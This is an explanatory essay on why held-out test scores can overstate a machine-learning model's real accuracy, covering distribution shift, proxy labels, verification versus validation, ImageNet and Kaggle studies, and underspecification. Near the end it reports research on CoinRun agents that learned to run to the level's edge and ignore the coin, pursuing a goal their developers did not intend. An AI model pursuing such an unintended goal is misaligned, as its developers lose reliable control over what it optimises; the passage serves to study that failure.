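Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the 0.1-point difference between the 2.0% score and the 2.1% error rate it estimates. With a million test photographs instead of 10,000, the inequality's margin would fall from 1.36 points to 0.14, and the score would be very close to 2.1%. The real error in use would still be 9.0%, about 6.9 points higher. The team would have a much narrower interval, but for a different error rate from the one it wanted to know. In this example, even the original interval, from 0.64% to 3.36%, contains neither 5.0% nor 9.0%.

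The sizes of the first two parts depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the factory's inspectors judge a sample of discs from the new foundry, and the model disagrees with them on 3.5%. Moving to the new discs first and then switching to the real loss gives 1.4 points for the shift and 5.5 for the proxy, again with 0.1 for sampling. The total is the same, but external testing with the inspectors' verdicts would reveal only the 1.4 points from the shift. The 5.5 points from the proxy would stay hidden, because the inspectors may be worse at judging the new discs than the old ones.

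Ben Recht draws a related distinction between three kinds of overfitting, which *train test split* (2025) reports. Statistical overfitting corresponds to sampling error. Adaptive overfitting comes from looking at the test set too often, and would add to the same part of the gap. Contextual overfitting arises when the new data differ from the old, as in a distribution shift. None of the three corresponds to the 2.9 points, because they all concern performance on a loss that somebody has already chosen.

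### Assumptions that would limit the shift

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) states that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold when the training cases and the new cases come from different sources. A guarantee about the new cases then has to relate the two sources. The best-known result that does this is by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, and *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) traces it to a triangle inequality for classification errors.

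Let h be the factory's model. Among all the models that the team could have fitted, let h* be the one with the lowest combined real error on old and new discs, and call that combined error λ (no relation to the λ in Hoeffding's argument). Whenever h is wrong about a new disc, either h* is wrong about it as well or the two models disagree. The error of h in use is therefore at most the error of h* in use plus the rate at which they disagree there. Let D be the largest amount by which any two available models can differ in their rates of disagreement on old and new discs. Then h and h* disagree on new discs at most D more often than on old ones. And they can only disagree about an old disc if one of them is wrong about it. Adding all this up gives:

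real error in use ≤ real error on the original source + D + λ

If D were 3.0 points and λ were 2.0, an error of 5.0% on the original source would guarantee an error of at most 10.0% in use.

The evidence for D is fairly easy to collect because D depends only on the inputs. The team can sometimes estimate it from unlabelled photographs of old and new discs, as *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2014) notes. D is still not easy to compute because it involves a search over every pair of models, which *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) lists as a practical weakness of the bound.

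λ is harder to estimate. Imagine that the new foundry uses a different alloy, and that a once harmless surface mark now indicates a crack. The photographs could look the same as before, making D zero, but the right answer for many of them would have changed. No model could then be right about both old and new discs, and λ would be large. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David's statement that then "there is no classifier that performs well on both the source and target domains". The theory usually assumes that λ is small, but to check this the team needs to know how some of the new discs really behave. A team with a good random sample of new discs whose behaviour is known hardly needs the bound, since it can score the model on that sample and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the result.

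### Assumptions that would limit the proxy gap

The same triangle inequality applies to the proxy. If the model is wrong about how a disc would behave, then either it disagrees with the inspector or the inspector is wrong. If the inspectors misjudge a fraction q of discs from the original source, the model's real error on that source and its disagreement with the inspectors can differ by at most q. In the example they differ by 2.9 points, so the inspectors must have misjudged at least 2.9% of the discs. A model that copied the inspectors perfectly would have a proxy error of zero and a real error of exactly q.

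Because q does not depend on the model, the factory can measure it once and apply the figure to every model tested against those inspectors on that source. To measure it, the factory needs a random sample of discs, both passed and rejected, for which it knows the inspector's verdict and how the disc would have performed on the road. Rejected discs never reach the road, so returns from garages won't be enough, and somebody has to test the sample on a brake dynamometer or cut it open. If 1,000 discs gave an error rate of 3.5%, an exact calculation would put q between roughly 2.5% and 4.8%.

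The simple form of the inequality also assumes that all errors count equally. If passing a dangerous disc is a hundred times worse than scrapping a sound one, the factory has to know how often the inspectors make each kind of mistake, because a low overall q could conceal a serious problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka make a similar point about weather forecasting. They argue that a government may use test scores to choose between forecasting models only if the scores reflect the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts. Evidence that they do has to come from the decisions, not from more held-out weather records.

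If the team treats q, D and λ as known, at 3.5, 3.0 and 2.0 points, it can set an upper limit on the real error in use. The limit is the held-out score of 2.0% plus 1.36 points for sampling, 3.5 for the inspectors and 5.0 for the new foundry, or about 11.9%. Only the first 3.4 points are justified by the held-out photographs, and the other 8.5 depend on what the factory knows about its inspectors and its new discs.

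## Whether held-out testing counts as verification, validation or neither

What a held-out score leaves open bears on whether held-out testing is verification or validation in the engineering sense. The argument that it is verification has five steps:

1. Engineers verify a product by checking it against specified requirements, and validate it by checking it against the needs of a particular use.
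2. In machine learning, the recorded labels state the right output for each input, and the loss states how much each departure from them counts. Together with a pass mark, they act as the model's specification.
3. In held-out testing, developers run the model on held-out inputs, compare its outputs with the labels and average the losses. They are checking whether the model conforms to this specification.
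4. Nothing in the procedure depends on whether the labels and the loss express what users need.
5. Held-out testing is therefore verification. Because the labels and the loss stand in for what users need, it is verification against a proxy objective.

To see why the fourth step is plausible, suppose the inspectors had been judging how clean each disc looked, while everyone else believed they were judging its strength. The machine-learning engineer would divide the photographs, fit her models and score the best one exactly as before. She might well report 98% agreement, because the inspectors would have judged the discs in the test and training photographs by the same standard.

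Held-out testing can still lead developers to question a label. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) points out that developers can display which part of an image a neural network relied on. If the output disagrees with the label but the network relied on the part that a person would look at, the label may be wrong. The held-out test picks out the case, but someone who can see what the image shows has to judge whether the label is wrong.

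Some engineers support the idea that examples act as a specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts a conventional component, which has a written functional specification, with a learned one, whose specification is its set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete.

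The wording of the conclusion depends on the definitions in the first step. Under the 1990 IEEE glossary's definition or the metrologists' definition, some held-out tests would count as validation or as part of it. Even then, any reason to think that the labels and the loss suit the use has to come from outside the held-out test.

### Validation in simulation science

Engineers who build computer simulations use "validation" for something very like held-out testing. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching slides on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, uses "verification" to mean assessing numerical errors, such as those a program makes when it solves a model's equations. Validation means comparing the model's outputs with measurements of the real system that the engineers did not use to develop the model.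 By this standard, a machine-learning engineer who scores a model on held-out data is validating it rather than verifying it, because she is comparing its outputs with observations.

However, ASME also ties validation to the model's intended use. The slides give the example of a city traffic model, which engineers should validate with data from rush hour, not from a quiet Sunday morning. Suppose a team has only Sunday data and splits it at random into training and test sets. The model may predict the held-out Sunday data very well, but a planner would learn almost nothing from that about whether commuters need a new road.

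ASME distinguishes the validation domain, the conditions under which engineers have compared the model with measurements, from the intended-use domain, the conditions under which people will rely on its predictions. The model has to extrapolate where the intended use goes beyond the validation domain, so engineers have to compare the two domains before they can say how far to trust the model. They then have to decide whether it is good enough for the use. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and held-out data involves neither step. A machine-learning team can add both, but it needs information about the intended use that the held-out data does not contain.

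Transport researchers don't agree on what validation involves. *Model Calibration and Validation From A Statistical Inference Perspective* (Ting, Lymburn and colleagues, 2023) reviews work on traffic models and describes two practices that share the name. In statistical validation, modellers measure accuracy on data that they did not use for fitting, as in machine learning. In scientific validation, they may use the same data but check outputs that they did not fit. For example, they might fit a simulation to traffic counts and then check whether it gets the queue lengths right. If the model is built on theory, they can also check whether the fitted parameters are plausible. An average driver reaction time of ten seconds would count against the model, however accurate its predictions were. The parameters of a typical machine-learning model don't represent quantities like reaction time, so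 this check is rarely possible.

Ting and colleagues also criticise the practice of fitting a model to the morning peak and validating it on the evening peak. They are right that the two sets of data come from different distributions, so there is no statistical reason to expect the model to do well on both. But if the planner needs evening forecasts, comparing the model's predictions with evening traffic is the most important evidence.

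The simulation usage shows that engineers have no single meaning of "validation", and that one established meaning is close to the one in machine learning. It is weaker evidence that a held-out score is enough. Simulation engineers also have less reason to worry about proxies. For example, a traffic model predicts travel times, which engineers can measure and planners usually want to know, whereas the brake-disc model predicts a proxy, the inspector's opinion.

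### Whether a data set can be a specification

A critic can also make the opposite objection, that held-out testing is too loose even for verification. In *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021) tried to match the vocabulary of software testing with that of machine learning. They found that some terms match well. For example, a software test case and a labelled example both consist of an input and an expected result.

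Other terms match badly between the two fields. In the IEEE definition, a specification sets out requirements in a complete, precise and verifiable manner. Developers cannot specify a learned component's behaviour this way, because it is derived from a sample of data. Software testers also write test requirements, which list what the test cases must cover, and measure how much of the list they have covered. For a model that recognises traffic signs on German roads, the list could include rain and a dirty camera lens. In practice, teams often write no list and stop testing when they reach the end of the sample they collected. If that sample contains no snow-covered signs, the test won't reveal the omission.

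Kuwajima and colleagues, who work for the car-parts maker DENSO, make a similar argument. They think test data could serve as a requirements specification if someone specified the data at the start, based on the conditions the car will meet. But developers usually just split the data they have into training and test sets. They then don't know how the test data relate to conditions on the road, or they assume without checking that the two are similar. Kuwajima and colleagues conclude that models developed this way "lack requirements specification".

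The same paper gives an example of what a better specification might contain. In it, 40% of the test cases come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. Each condition has its own required performance. On fine days, when many pedestrians are about, the model has to recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles. On fine nights it has to recognise 85% of each. A single overall accuracy figure could hide a failure in any of these conditions. A model that guessed at random between "pedestrian" and "vehicle" on rainy nights, and was always right otherwise, would still score about 95%.

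These criticisms are fair, but a narrow requirement is still a requirement. Jöckel and colleagues give the example of an accuracy of at least 95%, established with 99.9% confidence. A team could check this with 10,000 independent test images, on which a measured accuracy of about 96.9% would be enough by Hoeffding's inequality. The team would then have verified the model against a specification, though one that covers very little.

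Held-out testing is verification only if somebody has said beforehand what score, on what cases, would be acceptable. Without such a requirement, there is nothing to verify, and a team that scores a model and reports the result has only made a measurement. The test isn't validation either, because there is even less reason to think that a data set reflects what users need if nobody has specified what it should contain.

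### When the label is the outcome that matters

Some labels, unlike the inspectors' verdicts, are not plainly substitutes for what matters. Jöckel and colleagues mention labels that record whether a cancer therapy succeeded. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict this from patients' records, then tests it on patients its own doctors treated recently. The label is close to what patients care about, and the test cases come from the hospital where doctors will use the model. Of the three parts of the gap between score and use, the proxy is largely removed and the shift should be small. A good score would be strong evidence that the model is accurate for patients like these.

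This is close to validation, but incomplete. Somebody has to decide what "successful" means. If the hospital counts a therapy as successful when the tumour shrinks within six months, the label may ignore side effects and long-term survival, and the score won't show whether that definition is sensible. The hospital also has labels only for patients its doctors chose to treat, so it doesn't know how the therapy would have worked for the others, just as the factory never learns how its rejected discs would have performed on the road.

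Even perfect labels for every patient would not show whether the model helps patients. The hospital wants patients to get treatments that help them, and accurate predictions are useful only if they contribute to that. The model will change no decisions if the doctors can already tell who will respond. If they do act on its predictions, they may change the outcomes. For example, if the model wrongly marks a patient as a poor prospect and the doctors withhold the therapy, the hospital will never record the success that would have exposed the mistake. The held-out data can't show these effects, because doctors treated those patients before anyone was using the model. To validate the model, the hospital would have to compare patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors do not.

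Some aviation engineers have tried to bring held-out testing closer to real use. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, propose a way to certify models, such as one that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Engineers first list the conditions in which the model will operate, including location, weather, time of day and type of runway, and say how common each will be. A separate team keeps a "certification set" representing these conditions, which the developers never see. The pass mark comes from an analysis of what could go wrong with the whole aircraft. In the paper's example, the system may fail to detect the runway on at most one approach in 10,000.

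This answers much of the complaint that data sets lack a specification. The proposal still keeps two activities separate. Engineers consider the intended use when they choose the conditions and the pass mark, and they use the certification set to check the model against those choices. If they leave out a condition, a certification set built from the same list will probably leave it out too.

The proposal also requires a lot of data. To show by direct testing, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. The same illustration allows only one failure in a billion for functions whose loss would be catastrophic, which would take about three billion approaches. Durand and colleagues acknowledge that the number of test flights can be prohibitive, and base their framework on a statistical method that needs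 fewer test cases. Engineers who rely on such a method also have to justify its assumptions.

### How engineers assure learned components

Systems engineers have mostly kept their definitions of verification and validation and tried to fit learned components into them. Pullum writes in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, a draft article for SEBoK, that the high-level definitions do not change when a system contains AI. Engineers treat the AI element as a subsystem and check both the element and its connections to the rest of the system.

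Machine learning makes the checks harder. Pullum cites a survey in which engineers named the lack of an oracle as one of the main difficulties with machine learning. In software testing, an oracle is a means of telling whether an output is correct. Held-out testing avoids the difficulty by treating the recorded labels as correct. This is reasonable when the labels are good, but the engineers still need another way to find out whether they are.

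The National Academies divide the work in more detail, starting from the V-model, in which engineers move down one side of a V from requirements to detailed design, then up the other side through testing. In the verification phase, a team measures the error rate of each learned component on data collected for the purpose. They therefore place the activity most like held-out testing under verification, as the argument implies.

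But they ask for more than an ordinary held-out test. The engineers divide the system's operating conditions into scenarios and set a required performance for each. A separate verification and validation team writes its own data requirements and collects its own data. This replaces the usual assumption that the training and test data come from one fixed distribution. Randomly splitting the training collection would not meet this standard, so many held-out tests would not count as verification under it.

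In the same account, validation includes checking that a component's high accuracy doesn't come from a shortcut. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for bears. Engineers can look for such shortcuts by examining which parts of an image influence the output, or by changing the background and rerunning the model. Some assumptions can't be checked before the system is in use. For example, engineers can test whether a model recognises unfamiliar objects as unfamiliar, but they have to assume that the test objects resemble those the model will be given later.

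The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) released the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 (AIN, 2024). The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA says that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", so it is not binding, though companies can use it to prepare for approval.

In this paper, EASA uses "validation" in both senses. Companies have to validate the requirements for a learned component, and EASA expects experts to review whether the list of operating conditions is correct and complete. This is much like the early checking Boehm recommended. EASA also calls for three independent data sets, for training, validation and testing, and here "validation" has its machine-learning sense.

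EASA also defines generalisation and representativeness separately, though a single held-out score can make them hard to tell apart. A learning algorithm generalises if its models do well on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, while a data set is representative if its key characteristics are distributed like the inputs in the intended application. A random split gives evidence only about generalisation, so a company also has to compare its data with the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

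*CoDANN II* (2021), which EASA produced with the company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped process that adds a cycle of data collection, training and checking to the usual V. It has a step called "learning process verification" and a separate, later step for verifying the requirements of the larger system. The table of contents of EASA's earlier guidance for systems that assist people lists "training and learning process validation" before "learning process verification". These two steps seem to correspond to choosing a model on the validation set and assessing it on the test set. If so, EASA treats the final held-out score as evidence for verification and uses "validation" in its machine-learning sense for the earlier step.

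SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aircraft industry, set up a joint committee in 2019 to develop a standard specifically for learned components in aircraft. The committee's main document, described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), was still a draft in August 2025, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on it until mid-September. Publication was planned for June 2026, but it is not clear whether the committee met that date. Supporting material may take longer, since EUROCAE lists some of it with target dates as late as June 2027. For road vehicles, ISO published a specification on safety and artificial intelligence, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024.

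Companies that make ordinary software may think of validation differently. Wu (2024) interviewed 11 practitioners from nine software companies for *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*. Most said that validating a system in data-driven organisations means measuring how a machine-learning project affects the company's key metrics. These organisations typically use A/B tests, in which they give a new version to a randomly chosen group of users and compare the results with those of a group that keeps the old version.

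An A/B test is closer to validation than a held-out test because real users use the whole system. It can also reveal effects that developers could not have predicted from the model alone. Several of Wu's interviewees said it was nearly impossible to translate a change in a model accurately into a change in business metrics. The study is too small to show how common this view is. Wu found the participants through personal and professional connections, usually spoke to only one person per company, and interviewed mainly developers and scientists.

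A key metric can also be a proxy. An online shop might run a sound A/B test and find that a new recommendation model increases sales. But if customers send back more of what they buy, the shop could be worse off, and it will notice only if it counts returns too.

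## Controlled experiments on models with equal held-out scores

Researchers can find out how much a held-out score misses without deploying a model. They can collect a second set of test cases and score the same models again, or train one model many times and look for differences between the copies that the score doesn't reveal. The first large experiments of this kind, in 2019, tested whether years of repeated use had made scores on popular test sets misleading, a question that theory had left open.

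### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and it was the standard test of image recognition for most of the 2010s. By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same held-out photographs for almost a decade. Most used ImageNet's official validation set both to develop their models and to report the final score, so it served as both validation set and test set.

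Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Like ImageNet's creators, they took candidates from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using photographs uploaded during a similar period. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected those that belonged to a named class. Recht and colleagues also made a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten classes.

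Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. Sampling error can't explain these drops, because with 10,000 photographs it is about one point either way.

Two explanations remain. Researchers may have tuned their models to the quirks of the old photographs, or the new photographs may come from a slightly different distribution. For a single model the two are hard to separate, so Recht and colleagues compared many models from different years. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning. If tuning were to blame, they should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. They gained slightly more. Across the ImageNet models, the relation was close to a straight line:

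new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

By this formula, a model that scored 70% on the old photographs would score 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%, so a 10-point lead would grow to 11.1 points. The order of the models also hardly changed. The old scores were therefore a good basis for choosing a model, but they greatly overstated its accuracy on the new photographs.

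The straight line does not rule out every effect of repeated use. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning might have inflated all the scores by roughly the same amount. Later models would then still look better on both sets. To test this, they would have needed new photographs from exactly the original distribution, and nobody had kept any back.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" shows how much a small change in the data can matter. The researchers recorded the share of workers who had selected each candidate photograph for its class, then used different rules to build three test sets from the same pool. They checked all three by hand for wrong labels.

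| Rule for choosing photographs | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shares estimated for the old photographs | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take photographs with a share of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the photographs with the highest shares | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varies by about 14 points across the three test sets, roughly the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks published after AlexNet. Yet the description "correctly labelled Flickr photographs of 1,000 classes" fits all three. This supports the complaint that a data set is a poor specification unless somebody has stated what it should contain.

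Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later revised part of this explanation, arguing in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the matching was flawed. Each photograph's share was a noisy estimate because it came from a small number of workers, and a photograph with a high estimate often had a lower true share. The "matched" photographs were therefore harder than the old ones. After correcting for this, the team estimated that only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. This strengthens the case for distribution shift, since most of the drop can then be traced to how the researchers picked the photographs.

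### Repeated use in Kaggle contests

Machine-learning contests make it easier to isolate the effect of using the same test cases repeatedly. On the contest platform Kaggle, organizers usually divide the test cases at random into public and private parts. Participants submit predictions for all the cases without knowing which are which. They see only their public scores during the contest, and the private scores decide the winner. Both parts come from the same distribution, so if participants have tuned their models to the public cases, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

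In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, published the same year, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They focused on the 34 contests scored on accuracy. The largest of these had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 cases in the public part. Public and private accuracy were almost the same throughout. Among the top tenth of submissions, where tuning should have had the most effect, two of the four largest contests showed differences of about one point, with the public score higher in one and lower in the other.

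The size of such test sets helps. If all 35,247 models had been fixed in advance, the union bound would have guaranteed every public score to within about half a point. The contests with large differences mostly had small or badly divided test sets. One had a public part of only 90 cases, for which Hoeffding's margin is 14 points even for a single model. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so it had far fewer independent cases than recordings. In the contest with the largest difference, the organizers confirmed that the public and private parts came from different distributions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test cases and conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than repeated use of the test set.

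They did find traces of overfitting. A sensitive statistical test detected more small differences between public and private scores than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of cases, such a test can detect differences too small to matter. The study covers only classification, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for contests to predict quantities such as prices.

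Researchers have mostly accepted these results. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of contests, says its authors were "deeply surprised" that repeated use had not been a problem. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine-learning research, reviews possible reasons. One is that test sets with many classes are harder to exploit. Another, from Arora and Zhang in 2021, is that an expert can often reconstruct a successful model from a description too short to hold much information about particular test cases.

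The reassurance applies less well to small validation sets. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for a model's settings. Such a search can choose a setting that looks better on the validation data than one it already tried but does worse on new cases. This happened to some degree in about 40% of the searches. Repeated cross-validation reduced the problem substantially compared with a single held-out set.

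None of this evidence concerns the choice of loss, because each study scored its models by the same measure on both sets of cases.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The next experiments compare models that were produced by the same training procedure and have nearly equal held-out scores. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large body of text. They trained multiple copies of the same version of BERT further on MNLI, a set of labelled sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

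They did this 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of a small final component that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out pairs. On average, two models agreed on the label for 93.1% of the pairs. A developer would have had little reason to prefer one model to another.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This often works on MNLI, but it fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would have given 50% accuracy on such pairs. When the subject and object were swapped, as in this example, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged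 19%. On pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", it ranged from 4% to 76%.

HANS has six main categories, and the models varied this much in only one of them. In the three categories where the shortcuts give the right answer, nearly every model did very well. In two others, where the shortcuts fail, nearly every model did badly, with average accuracies of 5% and 13%. Held-out testing had therefore missed both a weakness that all the models shared and a difference between them. Training more copies can reveal the difference, but a team could still miss the shared weakness if it didn't test for it.

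Such a wide range is unlikely to be due to chance, and later research also suggests the difference is real. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues examined the same 100 models and found that the better and worse performers on these pairs lie in separate basins of the training loss landscape, where each point is a setting of the parameters and its height is the loss. The two basins are about equally deep, so minimising the loss does not favour either one.

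Small differences in held-out scores may not reflect real differences between models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes training the smaller of BERT's two standard versions 1,000 times on another sentence-pair task. The models' test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracies was only 0.21. Most of the spread came from which cases were in the test set. The 15% of models with the highest validation scores scored only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. But with the larger version of BERT, the true accuracies had a standard deviation of about 2.08 points, so some models really were better than others, and held-out testing could help find them.

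### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used the term "underspecification" for results like the BERT one. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Details such as the random starting values determine which of these models the developers get.

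Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Each infected person passes the disease to β others a day while nearly everyone is susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. At the start the number of infected people therefore grows at a rate of:

β − 1/D

Suppose the rate is 0.2 a day. This fits β = 0.3 and D = 10, but it fits β = 0.7 and D = 2 just as well, since 0.7 − 0.5 is also 0.2. Both versions match the early case counts, including any that the modeller held out from that period. But the standard equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first version, and about 4.5% in the second. A hospital ordering beds would need to know which was right. A study of how long patients remain infectious would help, but more case counts from the same weeks would not.

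Underspecification differs from a more familiar problem, in which the wrong model scores better on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the labels, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on held-out images. In an underspecified problem, a good model can score as well as a bad one, and developers could identify the good one if they tested for the right thing.

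To look for underspecification in larger systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing little more than the random numbers, and then ran stress tests on the copies. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on ImageNet. The copies had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. For 30 copies of a larger and more accurate network, the standard deviation was also about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs, and 1.9 points on photographs with badly reduced contrast. In these tests, a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was little or no guide to its accuracy on damaged ones.

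The differences between copies were still much smaller than the drop in accuracy they shared. Average accuracy for ResNet-50 fell from 75.9% to 19.7% on the pixelated photographs, so even the best copy did very badly. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation between copies was only 0.2 points. Picking the best copy would have helped with some kinds of shift but made almost no difference with others.

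Even with equal accuracy, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary photographs on average, and to 51% of those in ObjectNet. If the factory had two such models for its brake discs, it could compare their outputs on new discs without knowing the right answers. Frequent disagreement would indicate that at least one model was often wrong, but agreement would be less informative because both might share a weakness, as the BERT models did.

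The same paper reports experiments closer to medical use, with smaller samples. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease did about equally well on the standard test set but differed more on 287 images from a type of camera missing from the training data. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a model for skin conditions seemed to differ more on some skin types than overall. Of the four types D'Amour and colleagues checked, only one gave a result that chance did not easily explain (p = 0.03), and they call this analysis exploratory.

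D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 simple genetic models to predict the pressure inside people's eyes. Many genetic variants tend to occur together, so a model can use any one of a group with little effect on its accuracy. The models did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants the researchers classed as non-British. The correlation between the models' ranks on the two groups was only 0.135. The models were linear, so the problem isn't confined to large neural networks.

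D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they examined and describe it as ubiquitous in modern machine learning. Their results are good evidence that it can occur in many kinds of system, but they don't show how common it is, because the researchers chose both the applications and the stress tests and were looking for places where trained copies of the same model would differ. Estimating how often models with equal held-out scores differ in ways that matter to users would require testing a representative sample of systems, each under the conditions of its actual use. Their method could help, since a team can apply it by training its model several times, but the team would also need to know which conditions to test.

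### Agents that ran past the coin

The models described so far learned from recorded answers. In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, instead learns by taking actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that led to a numerical reward more likely. If the environment is a video game that generates its own levels, developers can do held-out testing on levels the agent has never played.

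*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels until the agents could reliably reach the coin, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dealt competently with the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

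Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were maximising a different reward. In CoinRun, the developers chose a reward for collecting the coin, but the agent behaves as if the reward were for reaching the right-hand end. The two rewards are equal whenever the coin is at that end, so no number of new levels of the original kind could distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that runs right.

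Langosco and colleagues report no held-out loss. The nearest equivalent is the reward collected on new levels with the coin in its usual place, but they say only that the trained agents did well on the training environment. Unlike McCoy and colleagues, they did not find tied models that behaved differently. Their agents failed in the same way whatever random seed they used in training, so the tie is between these agents and the ones they wanted to train.

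The researchers also tested whether the agents were moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. They made a wall that the character could pass through, and in all 114 trials in which an agent reached it, the agent kept going. The agents had a second component, the critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The two components had therefore come to depend on different features of the levels, and neither feature was the coin.

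A success rate alone might have hidden the problem by suggesting partial success. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that an agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A crude program that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin was often in its way. Recordings showed the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The paper promotes a proprietary remedy, and two of its five authors, including Armstrong, worked for the company Aligned AI, but the comparison with the crude program doesn't depend on the remedy. Armstrong and colleagues also scored the agents differently from Langosco and colleagues.

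Varying the coin's position slightly during training largely prevented the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at collecting it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later collect it anywhere. Both remedies are easy to implement, but developers must first realise that the coin's position matters.

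In CoinRun, the developers wanted the agent to collect the coin and rewarded it for doing so. The agent failed only because the levels changed, so the experiment is evidence that held-out testing can miss a failure even when the score measures the right thing. It doesn't support the claim that the score is usually a proxy for something else.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the developers cared about the colour or the shape. Neither the training reward nor a held-out score on yellow lines shows which they cared about, so a systems engineer would have to ask them.

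### The accuracy of reward models

With a chatbot, developers often can't write down a rule for a good answer. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, a common method takes the probability that a person prefers A to be:

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice. To test the reward model, developers hold back some pairs and count how often the preferred answer gets the higher score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

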